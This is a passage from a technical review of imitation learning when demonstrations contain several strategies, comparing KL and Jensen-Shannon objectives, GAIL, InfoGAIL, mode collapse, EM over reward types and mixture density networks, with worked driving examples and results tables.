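| 0.28 | 44% | 0.580 | 0.184 | 0.216 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 1.609 | 0.423 | 0.216 |

The switch comes at *e* = 0.25, where the mixed policy crashes half the time. The main experiment used *e* = 0.28, so its finding that the Jensen-Shannon divergence leads to averaging would have reversed if *e* had been below 0.25. Ke and colleagues vary *e* and describe this dependence. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, also switches at *e* = 0.25. Ke and colleagues connect it with DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches.

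Infinite KL values make both results look more robust than they are. If the learner took *a* 99.9% of the time and *b* 0.1% of the time, its forward KL would be 2.76, and the mixed policy's would still be lower as long as it crashed in fewer than 94% of runs. If the expert took *c* 1% of the time and split the rest evenly between *a* and *b*, the mixed policy's reverse KL would be finite, and lower than that of always taking *a* if it crashed in fewer than 28% of runs. A small number of bad demonstrations can therefore give a policy that crashes far more often than the experts a lower reverse KL than always taking *a*.

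### The 3×3 grid

The same paper repeats the comparison in a grid of nine squares with a start, an end and an undesirable square in the centre. The demonstrations go around both sides. Ke and colleagues enumerated every policy in the class and computed its state-action frequencies exactly, so sampling and training could not affect the result. The policy with the lowest reverse KL went right, along one of the demonstrated routes. The policies with the lowest forward KL and the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence went up, between the two routes.

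They then trained policies on both problems with policy gradients, estimating the divergence from samples. The reverse-KL policies again settled on one mode, and the others did not. These results show that the direction of the divergence can determine whether a policy settles on one mode, but the problems were tiny and the available policies were deliberately restricted so that none could copy the expert.

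### Tests on simulated robots

Ghasemipour and colleagues had two hypotheses about why adversarial methods usually outperform BC when demonstrations are scarce. One was that the adversarial methods also match the states that the experts visit. The other was that they use divergences that favour keeping a mode over covering all of them. FAIRL can separate these explanations, because it matches states but uses the forward KL. The average returns with four demonstrations were:

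| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | −62 | 82 | 1804 | 1435 |
| AIRL | 8043 | 6024 | 3979 | 3393 |
| FAIRL | 7924 | 6607 | 4297 | 3379 |

The direction of the KL can't explain a gap this large, since FAIRL and BC use the same one. AIRL and FAIRL also trained in the simulator, which BC did not. The table shows results for policies that always took their most likely action. When the policies sampled their actions instead, FAIRL's average return was higher than AIRL's on all four robots, whether there were 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the second hypothesis, but the averages cover only three training runs, and Ghasemipour and colleagues note that with enough tuning either method can outperform the other.

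None of this shows which direction is better when the expert has several modes, because the expert for each robot was a single trained policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues say their results neither support nor reject the second hypothesis, and that testing it requires experts with several modes.

A separate experiment used the reverse KL to train a simulated point to match a chosen distribution of positions, and the point reproduced complex distributions with several modes. Minimising the reverse KL therefore doesn't have to drop modes if the policy can match the target. But a single run can visit several modes in turn, so matching them doesn't require choosing between different actions in the same state.

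The larger tests by Ke and colleagues, which compared the reverse KL with GAIL on six simulated robots, were also limited to experts with a single mode. The reverse KL reached higher returns on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the two methods performed similarly on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. Both methods got stuck during training until Ke and colleagues mixed in some of the task's true reward, with a weight of 0.2, so the comparison is not a test of pure imitation.

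Another option is to learn the divergence during training. In *f-GAIL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) represent *f* indirectly with a neural network. They train the network to make the divergence between expert and learner as large as possible, and the policy to make it small. They expected the largest divergence to give the policy the most useful signal. On a walking task, their policies reached 80% to 95% of the expert's return, compared with 30% to 70% for GAIL and the reverse-KL method. Their experts were also policies trained on one reward, so the result is little evidence about choosing between strategies. In the three-action problem, a maximum over all f-divergences could not rank the policies, because always taking *a* has an infinite forward KL and the mixed policy has an infinite reverse KL.

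### The safety argument for keeping one mode

When no available policy can match the experts, Ke and colleagues want an objective that will "fail elegantly and safely". Like Arenz and Neumann, they therefore favour the reverse KL, which keeps the policy close to demonstrated behaviour but reduces its variety.

The argument doesn't determine which mode the policy will keep. If a share *w* of the experts take one route, the reverse KL of always taking that route is log(1/*w*). With a 60/40 split, the values are 0.51 for the majority route and 0.92 for the minority route, so an exact minimiser picks the majority route every time, and 40% of the experts have no influence on the policy's choice.

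Gradient-based training may not find that minimum. Suppose 95% of drivers pass on the right, and training starts with a policy that passes on the left with the experts' standard deviation of 0.1. Its reverse KL is about 3.0, compared with 0.05 for the same policy on the right. Moving to the right side in small steps would take the policy through the obstacle, where its reverse KL would exceed 40. The policy therefore stays on the left, where it started, even though only 5% of drivers pass on that side.

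Minimizing the reverse KL can also favor the minority route for a good reason. Take the 60/40 split again, but suppose that the majority drive their route with a standard deviation of only 0.05, while the policy can't reduce its own below 0.1. The mismatch in spread adds 0.81 to the reverse KL for the majority route, raising it to 1.32. The minority route, with a standard deviation of 0.1, still has a reverse KL of 0.92 and is now the better choice. This policy can follow it without leaving the range of the demonstrations, which is sensible if the majority are driving through a narrow gap.

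### Estimating the reverse KL from samples

Engineers have demonstrations, not the experts' probabilities. This matters least for the forward KL, because the average log-probability of the demonstrations measures it up to a constant. For the other divergences, Ke and colleagues train a function φ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\varphi(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[f^*(\varphi(x))],$$

where *f*\* is another function calculated from *f*. The result is never larger than the true divergence, and equals it only if φ can represent *f*′(*p*/*q*). For the reverse KL, *f*′(*u*) is −1/*u*, which has no lower limit as the experts' probability approaches zero. Ke and colleagues warn that an accurate estimate may require exponentially many samples. The difficulty is greatest for behaviour that the experts never showed, which is also the behaviour that the reverse KL is supposed to penalise most.

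Demonstrations alone may not determine which policy to choose. If the expert takes *c* 1% of the time, a sample of 100 demonstrations has a 37% chance of containing no *c*, in which case the engineer can't tell this expert from one who never takes it. With *e* = 0.4, the reverse KL is lower for always taking *a* if the expert never takes *c*, but lower for the mixed policy (0.43 against 0.70) if the expert takes *c* 1% of the time.

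Ke and colleagues also point out a sampling problem that affects the other divergences more than reverse KL. Suppose we knew the probabilities exactly but estimated the average in *D_f* by sampling the learner's actions. A learner that always takes *a* never produces a sample of *b*, so its estimated forward KL would be −0.35 instead of infinity, and its estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence would be 0.04 instead of 0.216. The reverse KL estimate would be exact. In the grid experiments, the estimates for the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence were also typically too low.

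An expert who can answer questions during training makes the reverse KL easier to estimate. The reverse KL between trajectories equals the number of steps times the average reverse KL between actions in the states the learner visits, so the expert only has to supply actions for those states. Ke and colleagues prove an error bound for such a method, but it contains the term 1/*c*, where *c* here is the smallest probability that the expert assigns to any action. If the expert never steers into the obstacle, *c* is zero and the bound is infinite.

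They also suggest adding noise to both the expert's and the learner's behaviour to keep the divergence finite, or penalising known violations directly. A collision penalty serves the same purpose as the obstacle feature in the MaxEnt reward, and it doesn't require an estimate of how rarely experts crash.

### Selecting a mode without running the policy

AIRL has to run unfinished policies to measure their state-action frequencies, which may be unacceptable on a real road. Adversarial Behavioral Cloning (ABC), the method of Hudson and colleagues, works entirely from recorded data:

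1. Pair the experts' recorded states with random actions.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish these pairs from the experts' own state-action pairs.
3. Adjust the policy so that its action in each recorded state gets a higher score from the classifier.
4. From time to time, add the policy's own actions to the false examples and retrain the classifier.

In each state, the classifier's score tends to be highest where expert actions are most concentrated, so the policy moves towards a peak of the expert action distribution instead of its mean. When trained on the pooled demonstrations of travel to two corners, ABC earned a reward of 758 and BC earned 0.22. ABC earned 778 and 751 when trained on each corner separately, so pooling caused no visible loss. Adding random trajectories to the Hopper data reduced ABC's reward only from 622 to 527, while BC's fell to 10.

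These are good results on small problems, but Hudson and colleagues report rewards, not how often the policy went to each corner. They leave the relation between ABC and the reverse KL to future work. The procedure climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the most common mode. A deterministic network's output also changes continuously with the state, so a policy that passes on the left from some positions and on the right from others must produce intermediate actions somewhere between them, although that region may be very narrow.

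If the recordings include rewards, an engineer can choose the mode by its value. In *Learning on One Mode*, Wang, Jin and Montana (2025) fit a mixture density network to the recorded actions, so that each Gaussian in the mixture represents a mode. They also learn each action's expected future reward, assuming the data-collecting policy continues afterwards. A mode's value is the average of this expected reward over actions drawn from its Gaussian. In each state, the method selects the Gaussian with the highest value and draws actions from it. It then trains a single-Gaussian policy to imitate those actions, giving more weight to the better ones.

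Their clearest test uses a simulated arm and data with four recorded trajectories for each situation, one to each of four goals. One goal earns a reward of 2 and the others earn 1. The average scores on three versions of the task were:

| Method | Reach | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC with one Gaussian | 14.3 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| Mixture density network | 17.1 | 18.9 | 8.1 |
| One Gaussian, better actions weighted more (AWAC) | 32.4 | 26.8 | 22.7 |
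| Best generative model tested | 42.3 | 41.8 | 30.5 |
| One selected mode | 47.2 | 44.3 | 34.2 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 53% over the baselines, but the lead over the best competitor was only 6% to 12%. The mixture network reproduced all four modes and still barely beat BC on the reaching task. If it had chosen one goal at random and kept to it, its expected score would have been about five-eighths of the selected-mode score, or 29.5. It probably scored less because it sampled from the mixture again at every step and switched between goals.

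On D4RL, a standard collection of offline reinforcement learning datasets, the method had the highest average score on 12 of 15 tasks. Some of these datasets were recorded during a policy's training, and Wang and colleagues consider them highly multimodal because they contain actions from many versions of the policy. But those versions may differ only gradually, without gaps between their actions, so the four-goal test is better evidence of how the method handles separate modes.

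The number of Gaussians also matters. With two Gaussians to cover four goals, a single Gaussian extended beyond the recorded actions, and the policy learned actions that weren't in the data. With 20 or 50, the selected Gaussian shrank almost to a point. Scores stopped improving beyond ten Gaussians on some D4RL datasets but kept rising up to 20 on others.

Recorded rewards do not prevent stitching if they depend on information missing from the state. Every expert in the delivery example reached the right customer, so both turns at the second fork appear equally valuable, whichever warehouse the van came from.

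## Training adversarially with GAIL and InfoGAIL

GAIL needs no recorded rewards, because a classifier supplies the reward during training. Researchers disagree about whether it averages demonstrations of several strategies or keeps one strategy and drops the rest, and experiments support both claims. In one driving test, the policy instead changed strategy halfway through a run.

### GAIL's training loop

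Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start with expert trajectories, a policy network and a classifier network. They then repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the classifier to distinguish these pairs from the experts' pairs.
3. Turn the classifier's output into a reward and improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with a limit on how far the policy can change in one step.

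Let *D* be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from an expert, as for AIRL. The reward is −log(1 − *D*). (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which changes the formula but not the method.) For an ideal classifier, the reward equals

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\right).$$

If the experts pass the obstacle equally often on each side, but the current policy passes on the left in 90% of runs and on the right in 10%, the reward is 0.44 for the left, 1.79 for the right and 0 for driving into the obstacle. The next update therefore makes passing on the right more likely. Once the policy passes equally often on each side, both rewards are 0.69 and updates no longer favor either side.

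If the classifier is ideal at every step, this procedure minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between state-action frequencies, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still gives the objective in that form. Ho and Ermon also use a theorem that only one policy can have a given set of frequencies. That policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho_E(s,a')} .$$

For a pool of experts, it takes each action as often as the pool did in that state. Behaviour cloning with unlimited data and a fully flexible output would produce the same policy. At its optimum, then, GAIL neither averages nor collapses, although it can still stitch different experts' routes together. (This ignores the bonus for randomness, which Ho and Ermon switched off in every task except Reacher, a simulated arm.)

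The experiments in "Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" don't show how close GAIL gets to this optimum when strategies differ, because the expert in each of the nine simulated control tasks was a policy trained on one reward. On Humanoid, the hardest task, GAIL matched the expert, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

### Evidence of averaging, switching and collapse

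The evidence for averaging comes from *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017), which extends GAIL to several strategies. In the paper's simplest test, a point moves across a plane at constant speed, and the policy observes its last five positions. The unlabelled demonstrations follow three different, roughly circular paths. GAIL also produced circular paths but didn't separate the three, and Li and colleagues say it tried to learn "an average policy".

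The outcome was different in the overtaking test, where people drove a simulated car past another one, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The GAIL policy showed a form of stitching, passing on the right and then swinging suddenly to the left once it was in front.

Li and colleagues blame the classifier, which receives one state-action pair at a time. The policy therefore only has to match most of the experts' pairs, not any whole trajectory. That explains why the classifier doesn't penalize the swing, because some demonstrators were on the left at that point. But it doesn't explain why the policy didn't stay on the right. This may be because a policy that always stays right gets a reward of only 0.41 there, while an ideal classifier would give a much higher reward for the left-hand positions that the policy never visits. The policy can't move left while the two cars are side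 by side, but it can once it has passed the other car.

*Distributional Cloning for Stabilized Imitation Learning via ADMM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) has the clearest pictures of collapse. The expert moved a simulated arm to four targets about equally often, and the policy trained with GAIL mostly visited one. With two targets, it visited only one. But when the expert ran both forwards and backwards in a running task, GAIL's distribution of speeds showed neither mode clearly.

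The numbers for the four-target task are less convincing than the picture. Zhang and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance, which is how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. It was 0.41 for GAIL and 0.40 for their own method, which they say covers all four targets. A policy that visited only one target would have to move about three-quarters of its probability elsewhere, so the difference should be much larger. Either GAIL reached more targets than the picture suggests or the measure is insensitive to missing ones.

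Later papers often state one outcome as a general rule. Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* that GAIL captures only some of the experts' behaviours. They cite *InfoGAIL*, but the tests in that paper show averaging and switching. Zhu, Kaushik and colleagues (2023) write in *Imitation-guided Multimodal Policy Generation from Behaviourally Diverse Demonstrations* that methods such as behaviour cloning and GAIL may either average the modes or settle on one, which fits the evidence better.

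### Why the starting point matters

Ke and colleagues had already argued that minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence can produce either a policy that averages the experts' strategies or one that keeps a single strategy. In the driving illustration, the wide Gaussian centred on the obstacle has a divergence of about 0.40 from the experts, while a narrow Gaussian on one of their routes has a divergence of 0.22. GAIL would therefore keep one route if it could find the better of these two policies.

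Now suppose training starts with a narrow Gaussian in the middle of the obstacle, which is roughly what squared-error cloning produces. This policy hardly overlaps with either group of drivers, so its divergence is close to the maximum of 0.69 and barely changes when the policy moves slightly to either side. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) demonstrates this by moving one Gaussian away from another distribution until the gradient of the divergence vanishes. An imperfect classifier may still give the policy a direction to move in, but if the experts are evenly split, it could pull the policy equally hard toward both sides.

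Li and colleagues initialised their policies by behaviour cloning, so some of the averaging they attribute to GAIL may have predated adversarial training. Their driving policies were also Gaussians with a fixed standard deviation, which can't represent a choice between two sides in the same state. In *EBGAN-MDN*, by contrast, the adversarial network without a mixture output collapsed.

### How training can cause collapse

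GAIL adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a classifier can't distinguish from real ones. GANs often produce only a few of the kinds of image, or modes, in their training data. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Ian Goodfellow argues that the Jensen-Shannon divergence isn't the cause. GANs that minimise approximations of the forward KL also drop modes, and generators often drop more modes than they would by minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

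Goodfellow suggests that the order of optimisation may cause mode collapse. A generator optimised against the best possible classifier must cover all the modes, because that classifier would detect any omission. But if the classifier is fixed while the generator is optimised, the generator scores best by always producing the one output that the classifier rates most likely to be real. Training alternates between updating the two networks, and nothing ensures that this solves the first problem rather than the second.

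Training can cycle between strategies. When the driver passes on the left in 90% of runs, the current classifier gives a reward of 1.79 for passing on the right and 0.44 for passing on the left, so the best response is to pass on the right every time. The next classifier then gives only 0.41 for the right and far more for the left, and the policy moves back. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) shows a generator cycling through the modes of a mixture of Gaussians as the classifier learns to reject each one in turn. An engineer who tested only the final policy would see collapse, while copies saved at different stages of training would show different routes.

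GAIL's limit on the size of each policy update should dampen such cycles, but small updates don't help a policy return to a route it has almost stopped using. The simulator is a black box, as Li and colleagues note, so GAIL can't trace the classifier's reward back through it to a better action and has to learn from the actions the policy tries. If a policy passes on the right once in 1,000 runs, an ideal classifier would give a reward of 6.2 for passing on the right and only 0.41 for passing on the left. But a batch of 50 runs has a 95% chance of containing no pass on the right, and the policy would then receive none of the larger rewards from that batch.

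*Generative Adversarial Networks* attributes mode collapse more to the loss function. The gradient of the original GAN loss can vanish, so engineers often replace the generator's loss with one that behaves like the reverse KL, and this replacement promotes mode collapse. The argument doesn't apply to GAIL as Ho and Ermon define it, because their policy reward corresponds to the original loss, but it could apply to an implementation that uses log *D* as the reward.

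These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has shown which of them matters most in practice. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) says that how collapse occurs in practice "remains a mystery". In one of its toy models, a GAN collapsed to a point when regularisation was weak and converged when it was stronger. In another, numerical errors from a finite learning rate were enough to cause collapse.

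### InfoGAIL's latent code

InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, a latent code *c*. It draws a code before each run and keeps it fixed throughout. The policy is π(*a* | *s*, *c*), so even a Gaussian policy can pass on the left with one code and on the right with the other.

GAIL's objective doesn't require the policy to use the code. Li and colleagues gave their GAIL baseline a code too, and it still failed to separate the three circular paths. InfoGAIL therefore adds a bonus for the mutual information between the code and the trajectory τ:

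$$I(c;\tau)=H(c)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(c\mid\tau)\big].$$

Here *P*(*c* | τ) is the true probability of each code given the trajectory. It is unknown, so Li and colleagues train another network, *Q*, to guess the code. Replacing *P* with *Q* gives

$$I(c;\tau)=H(c)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\big]\;\ge\;H(c)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big].$$

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. With two equally likely codes, *H*(*c*) is 0.69. The lower bound is 0.59 if *Q* always gives the correct code a probability of 90%, and zero if *Q* always gives each code 50%. The policy can raise the bound by behaving in ways that reveal its code.

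The training loop is otherwise similar to GAIL's:

1. Draw a code for each run and run the policy with it.
2. Update the classifier on the policy's and the experts' state-action pairs.
3. Train *Q* to recover the codes from the policy's own pairs.
4. Update the policy, using both the classifier's reward and the bonus for revealing its code.

Processing whole trajectories of camera images would take a lot of computation, so in practice *Q* also receives a single state-action pair. While a car is still approaching the one it will overtake, both strategies may look the same, and *Q* can't reliably identify the code. The policy could therefore get a larger bonus by revealing its code early, for example by keeping to one side of the lane. The classifier discourages this only if the experts didn't drive that way.

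InfoGAIL also assumes that the share of each code is known before training. Li and colleagues used equal shares in all their tests of separate strategies.

### The overtaking test

For overtaking, Li and colleagues used two codes and 80 trajectories of 100 frames each. Early in training, the policy didn't distinguish between the two sides and often crashed, which they attribute to the initial behaviour cloning. By the end, the policy passed on the left with one code and on the right with the other, with few exceptions.

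They measured how well *Q* sorted the demonstrators' state-action pairs into the two strategies, although it had received no labels for them:

| Method | Pairs assigned correctly |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% |
| k-means clustering | 55.4% |
| Principal component analysis | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | 81.9% |
| Support vector machine, trained on labels | 85.8% |
| Convolutional network, trained on labels | 90.8% |

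InfoGAIL came much closer to the supervised methods than to ordinary clustering. A perfect score may be impossible, because some frames probably contain no clue to which side the driver will choose. If the supervised network made errors only on such frames, these frames would make up about 18% of the total. The table measures how well *Q* recognises the demonstrators' strategies, but not how often the policy carries out each one.

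Besides adding the latent code to the original GAIL, Li and colleagues rewarded the car for every step without a crash. They also replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which still reflects how far apart two distributions are when they don't overlap. They considered this replacement especially important for distributions with many modes.

Averaging can also return when the policy is given an intermediate code. In another test, demonstrators took a turn in either the inside or the outside lane, and InfoGAIL learned one code for each. Given a code halfway between the two, the car drove a path between the lanes. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that the policy generalises, and such a path does little harm on an empty track. In the overtaking test, however, a path halfway between the two strategies would lead into the other car.

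The paper also reports that InfoGAIL drove an average distance of 1,227, compared with 914 for GAIL and 1,204 for human drivers. None of the policies in that experiment used a latent code, so these distances are not evidence about modes. The improvement over GAIL came from the Wasserstein distance, an added reward for driving fast, and a replay buffer that reuses earlier runs.

### When the policy ignores the code

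Vahabpour and colleagues tested InfoGAIL on tasks with more strategies and got much worse results. One of their experts ran at many speeds, and the code was supposed to control the speed. The mutual information between InfoGAIL's code and the resulting speed was 0.145, compared with 1.584 for their best method, so the code had little effect on InfoGAIL's policy.

They also tested VAE-GAIL, their name for an older alternative from *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (2017) by Wang and co-workers. An encoder network compresses each demonstration into a continuous code, and both the policy and the classifier receive it. The classifier can then reject a pass on the left when the code came from a pass on the right. Engineers also don't have to guess the share of each strategy, because they can draw the codes from the demonstrations.

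Vahabpour and colleagues' own methods find codes by search instead of encoding. For each demonstration, they try several codes and train the policy with whichever already gives the smallest error. SOG-BC uses this for behaviour cloning, and SOG-GAIL adds GAIL's adversarial reward. These are the average rewards on their seven tasks with a fixed set of strategies:

| Task | InfoGAIL | VAE-GAIL | SOG-BC | SOG-GAIL | Expert |
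|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three circular paths | 766 | 912 | 992 | 986 | 998 |
| Ant, 2 directions | 221 | −385 | 1,165 | 1,101 | 1,069 |
| Ant, 6 directions | −15 | −573 | 1,073 | 1,023 | 1,032 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 directions | 484 | 84 | 222 | 1,533 | 1,686 |
| Humanoid, 6 directions | 1,334 | 2,286 | 5,996 | 5,458 | 6,207 |
| Walker, 6 speeds | 947 | 1,184 | 1,915 | 1,699 | 1,965 |
| Hopper, 6 speeds | 1,217 | 1,066 | 2,222 | 2,015 | 2,230 |

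The evaluation scores each code on the reward for one strategy, using the pairing of codes and strategies with the highest total reward. A policy that ran forwards with both codes would therefore lose reward on the backward strategy. A policy that fell over would also lose reward, so a low score in the table could mean either a missing strategy or poor control. Vahabpour and colleagues also ran the older methods themselves, and less tuning of those methods could account for part of the gap.

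Adding the adversarial reward to SOG-BC lowered the score in six of the seven tasks, which suggests that the search for codes was mainly responsible for separating the strategies. In the seventh, HalfCheetah, the score rose from 222 to 1,533. Vahabpour and colleagues attribute the increase to GAIL's exploration, which helped with a difficult task.

In an eighth task, a robot arm had to reach targets anywhere inside a cube. Given the code for a particular demonstration, VAE-GAIL reached that demonstration's target in 18.6% of cases, SOG-GAIL in 97% and SOG-BC in 100%. A code can therefore influence the behaviour but fail to select the intended one.

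### When the assumed shares are wrong

Even a policy that uses its code fully may use it to distinguish the wrong things. Consider an illustration, built for this reference, in which most drivers pass on the right, and half the drivers on each side are fast and half slow. InfoGAIL has two equally likely codes, and the policy can take only one side with each. It could use one code for each side. Or it could pass on the right with both codes, once fast and once slow. *Q* can recover the code equally well in either case, so the choice depends on the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

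| Experts on right / on left | One code for each side | Both codes on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.216 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.051 | 0.075 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.102 | 0.036 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.142 | 0.018 |

Once more than about 83% of drivers pass on the right, the objective favours dropping the left-hand route. The information bonus doesn't prevent this, because it rewards any difference in behaviour between codes, as long as *Q* can recognise it. A more flexible policy could match the experts exactly by using the code to set speed and choosing a side at random, but then nobody could use the code to select a side.

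The obvious remedy is to learn the shares during training. Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Ess-InfoGAIL*, do this and also label between 0.5% and 2% of the data with its strategy. They tested the method on five tasks with unbalanced demonstrations. Their main measure, normalised mutual information, is 1 when the codes correspond perfectly to the true strategies and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over the five tasks, the scores were:

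| Method | Labelled data | Learns the shares | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | none | no | 0.35 |
| InfoGAIL | none | no | 0.57 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | none | yes | 0.57 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL with fixed shares | 0.5–2% | no | 0.75 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.5–2% | yes | 0.79 |

Learning the shares made no difference on average without labels and added only 0.04 with them, so most of the improvement probably came from the labels. The comparison is imperfect because Elastic-InfoGAIL also uses a different loss. Another method, ACGAIL, had labels for all the data but scored only 0.66. Fu and colleagues suggest that the imbalance interfered with its training, whereas their own labelled examples included equal amounts of each strategy.

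Imbalance alone doesn't explain InfoGAIL's failures in these tests. On an arm-reaching task with six hidden targets, its score fell only from 0.33 to 0.29 as the ratio between the most and least common strategies rose from 20 to 200. With two targets and a ratio of 100, it also scored only 0.33. Fu and colleagues didn't report results for this task with balanced data, so InfoGAIL might have struggled even without the imbalance.

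Ess-InfoGAIL needs few labels, but they must cover every strategy. On the arm task, the network that identifies the strategy was almost 92% accurate with 0.5% of the data labeled, or about ten runs per target. An engineer must therefore know how many strategies there are and find examples of each, including the rare ones that GAIL is most likely to drop.

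## Representing several strategies: mixtures of rewards and multimodal policies

Ess-InfoGAIL needs labelled examples of every strategy. Without labels, an engineer can estimate which expert follows which strategy while fitting a separate reward to each strategy, or can train a policy whose output distribution can have several modes. Both approaches can still average strategies, though less obviously than regression does.

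### Sorting experts into types

If the engineer knew each expert's type, fitting one reward per type would be straightforward. If the engineer knew the rewards, the demonstrations would reveal the types. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between these two problems. With *K* types, let $w_k$ be the share of experts in type *k*, and $\theta_k$ that type's reward weights. Starting from a guess, EM repeats two steps:

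1. For each expert *i*, with demonstrations $\tau_i$, compute the probability of belonging to each type:

$$r_{ik}=\frac{w_k\,P(\tau_i\mid\theta_k)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(\tau_i\mid\theta_j)} .$$

2. Set $w_k$ to the average of $r_{ik}$ over the experts. Refit $\theta_k$ by MaxEnt IRL, giving expert *i*'s demonstrations the weight $r_{ik}$.

Neither EM step can lower the likelihood of the demonstrations, though the algorithm may stop at a local optimum. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babes, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) derives an EM procedure of this kind that works with several IRL methods. The fitted types then help identify the intention behind a new trajectory.

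The three routes from the MaxEnt illustration show what this gains over a single reward. Route A is fast and risky, B is slow and safe, and M is halfway between them on both features. Suppose half the drivers take A on 90% of their trips, M on 9% and B on 1%, while the other half take B on 90%, M on 9% and A on 1%. M's share of all trips is 9%, but a single reward fitted to all the trips gives each route a 33% share. Two rewards, one for each group of drivers, reproduce the true shares.

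Suppose the starting guess is that the first type takes A, M and B on 57%, 29% and 14% of trips, and the second type takes them on 14%, 29% and 57%. A trip on A is then four times as likely to come from the first type, and a trip on M is equally likely to come from either. For a driver who took A, A and M, the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the first type, so 94% of the weight of these trips goes to the first reward. As EM approaches the true proportions, these odds rise to 10,000 to 1. The two rewards must start out different, because otherwise EM fits both to the same data at every step and returns the pooled reward twice.

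EM also needs several trips per driver. With only one trip each, a quite different pair of types would fit the same totals perfectly, with 44% of drivers always taking A and the rest taking B on 81% of trips, M on 16% and A on 3%. Repeated trips distinguish this pair from the earlier pair, in which drivers who prefer A sometimes take M.

A planner that uses a mixture of rewards can reintroduce averaging. In the first type's reward, A scores 2.3 more than M, and M scores 2.3 more than B. The second type's reward reverses these differences. If the planner averages the two rewards, every route gets zero, just as it did when one reward was fitted to the pooled demonstrations. To avoid this, the planner has to choose a type first or ask the passenger.

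### Choosing the number of types

Adding types never lowers the best achievable likelihood, so likelihood alone can't determine the number of types, *K*. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of types. Once *n* experts have been assigned, the next one joins an existing type with $n_k$ members with prior probability $n_k/(n+\alpha)$ and starts a new type with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$. A sampling algorithm explores assignments of experts to types and rewards that fit the demonstrations well under this prior.

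For example, suppose 50 drivers all belong to the type that prefers A, α is 1, and the next driver takes B. For simplicity, assume that drivers of a new type are indifferent between the routes. The prior odds are 50 to 1 in favour of the existing type, but a trip on B is 37 times as likely under the new type, so the probability that this driver belongs to a new type is 43%. If the driver takes B on three trips in a row, the odds in favour of a new type are about 1,000 to 1.

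The engineer still has to choose α or put a prior on it. Before any data are observed, the average number of types among 100 experts is 5.2 for α = 1 and 1.5 for α = 0.1. More types mean less data for each reward. Chen and colleagues found that rewards fitted to each strategy separately were less accurate than rewards that had a part shared across strategies.

### Mixture densities

A policy can represent several modes without any reward. Bishop's mixture density network outputs the weights, means and standard deviations of several Gaussians:

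$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(s)\,\mathcal N\big(a;\mu_k(s),\sigma_k(s)^2\big).$$

Training minimises −log π(*a* | *s*). The gradient with respect to $\mu_k$ is

$$r_k\,\frac{\mu_k-a}{\sigma_k^2},$$

where $r_k$ is the probability that Gaussian *k* produced the action, as in the first step of EM. Each Gaussian therefore moves mainly towards the actions it already explains best. In the driving illustration, one Gaussian can settle on each side of the obstacle, and the average log-likelihood rises from −1.42 for a single Gaussian to 0.19.

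As with EM, two Gaussians that start out identical receive the same gradient and stay identical. The program that runs the policy must also choose one Gaussian rather than use the mixture's mean, which is still 0, in the middle of the obstacle.

### A latent code for the strategy

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) replaces the list of Gaussians with a latent code *z*. During training, an encoder network reads the state and the expert's action and produces a distribution over codes, *q*(*z* | *a*, *s*). A decoder network turns a code and the state back into an action. When the robot runs, there is no expert action to encode, so the code comes from a prior *p*(*z* | *s*), often a standard normal distribution. The loss is

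$$\text{reconstruction error}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s)\big).$$

The KL term keeps the training codes close to those the robot will sample. But if the term makes the encoder's output the same for every action, the code carries no information about the action, and the decoder has to predict the action from the state alone, as in ordinary regression.

Averaged over the data, the KL term splits into two parts:

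$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=I(A;Z\mid S)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term is the information the code carries about the action beyond what the state reveals. The second measures how far $\bar q$ is from the prior, where $\bar q$ is the distribution of codes in a given state after averaging over the experts' actions.

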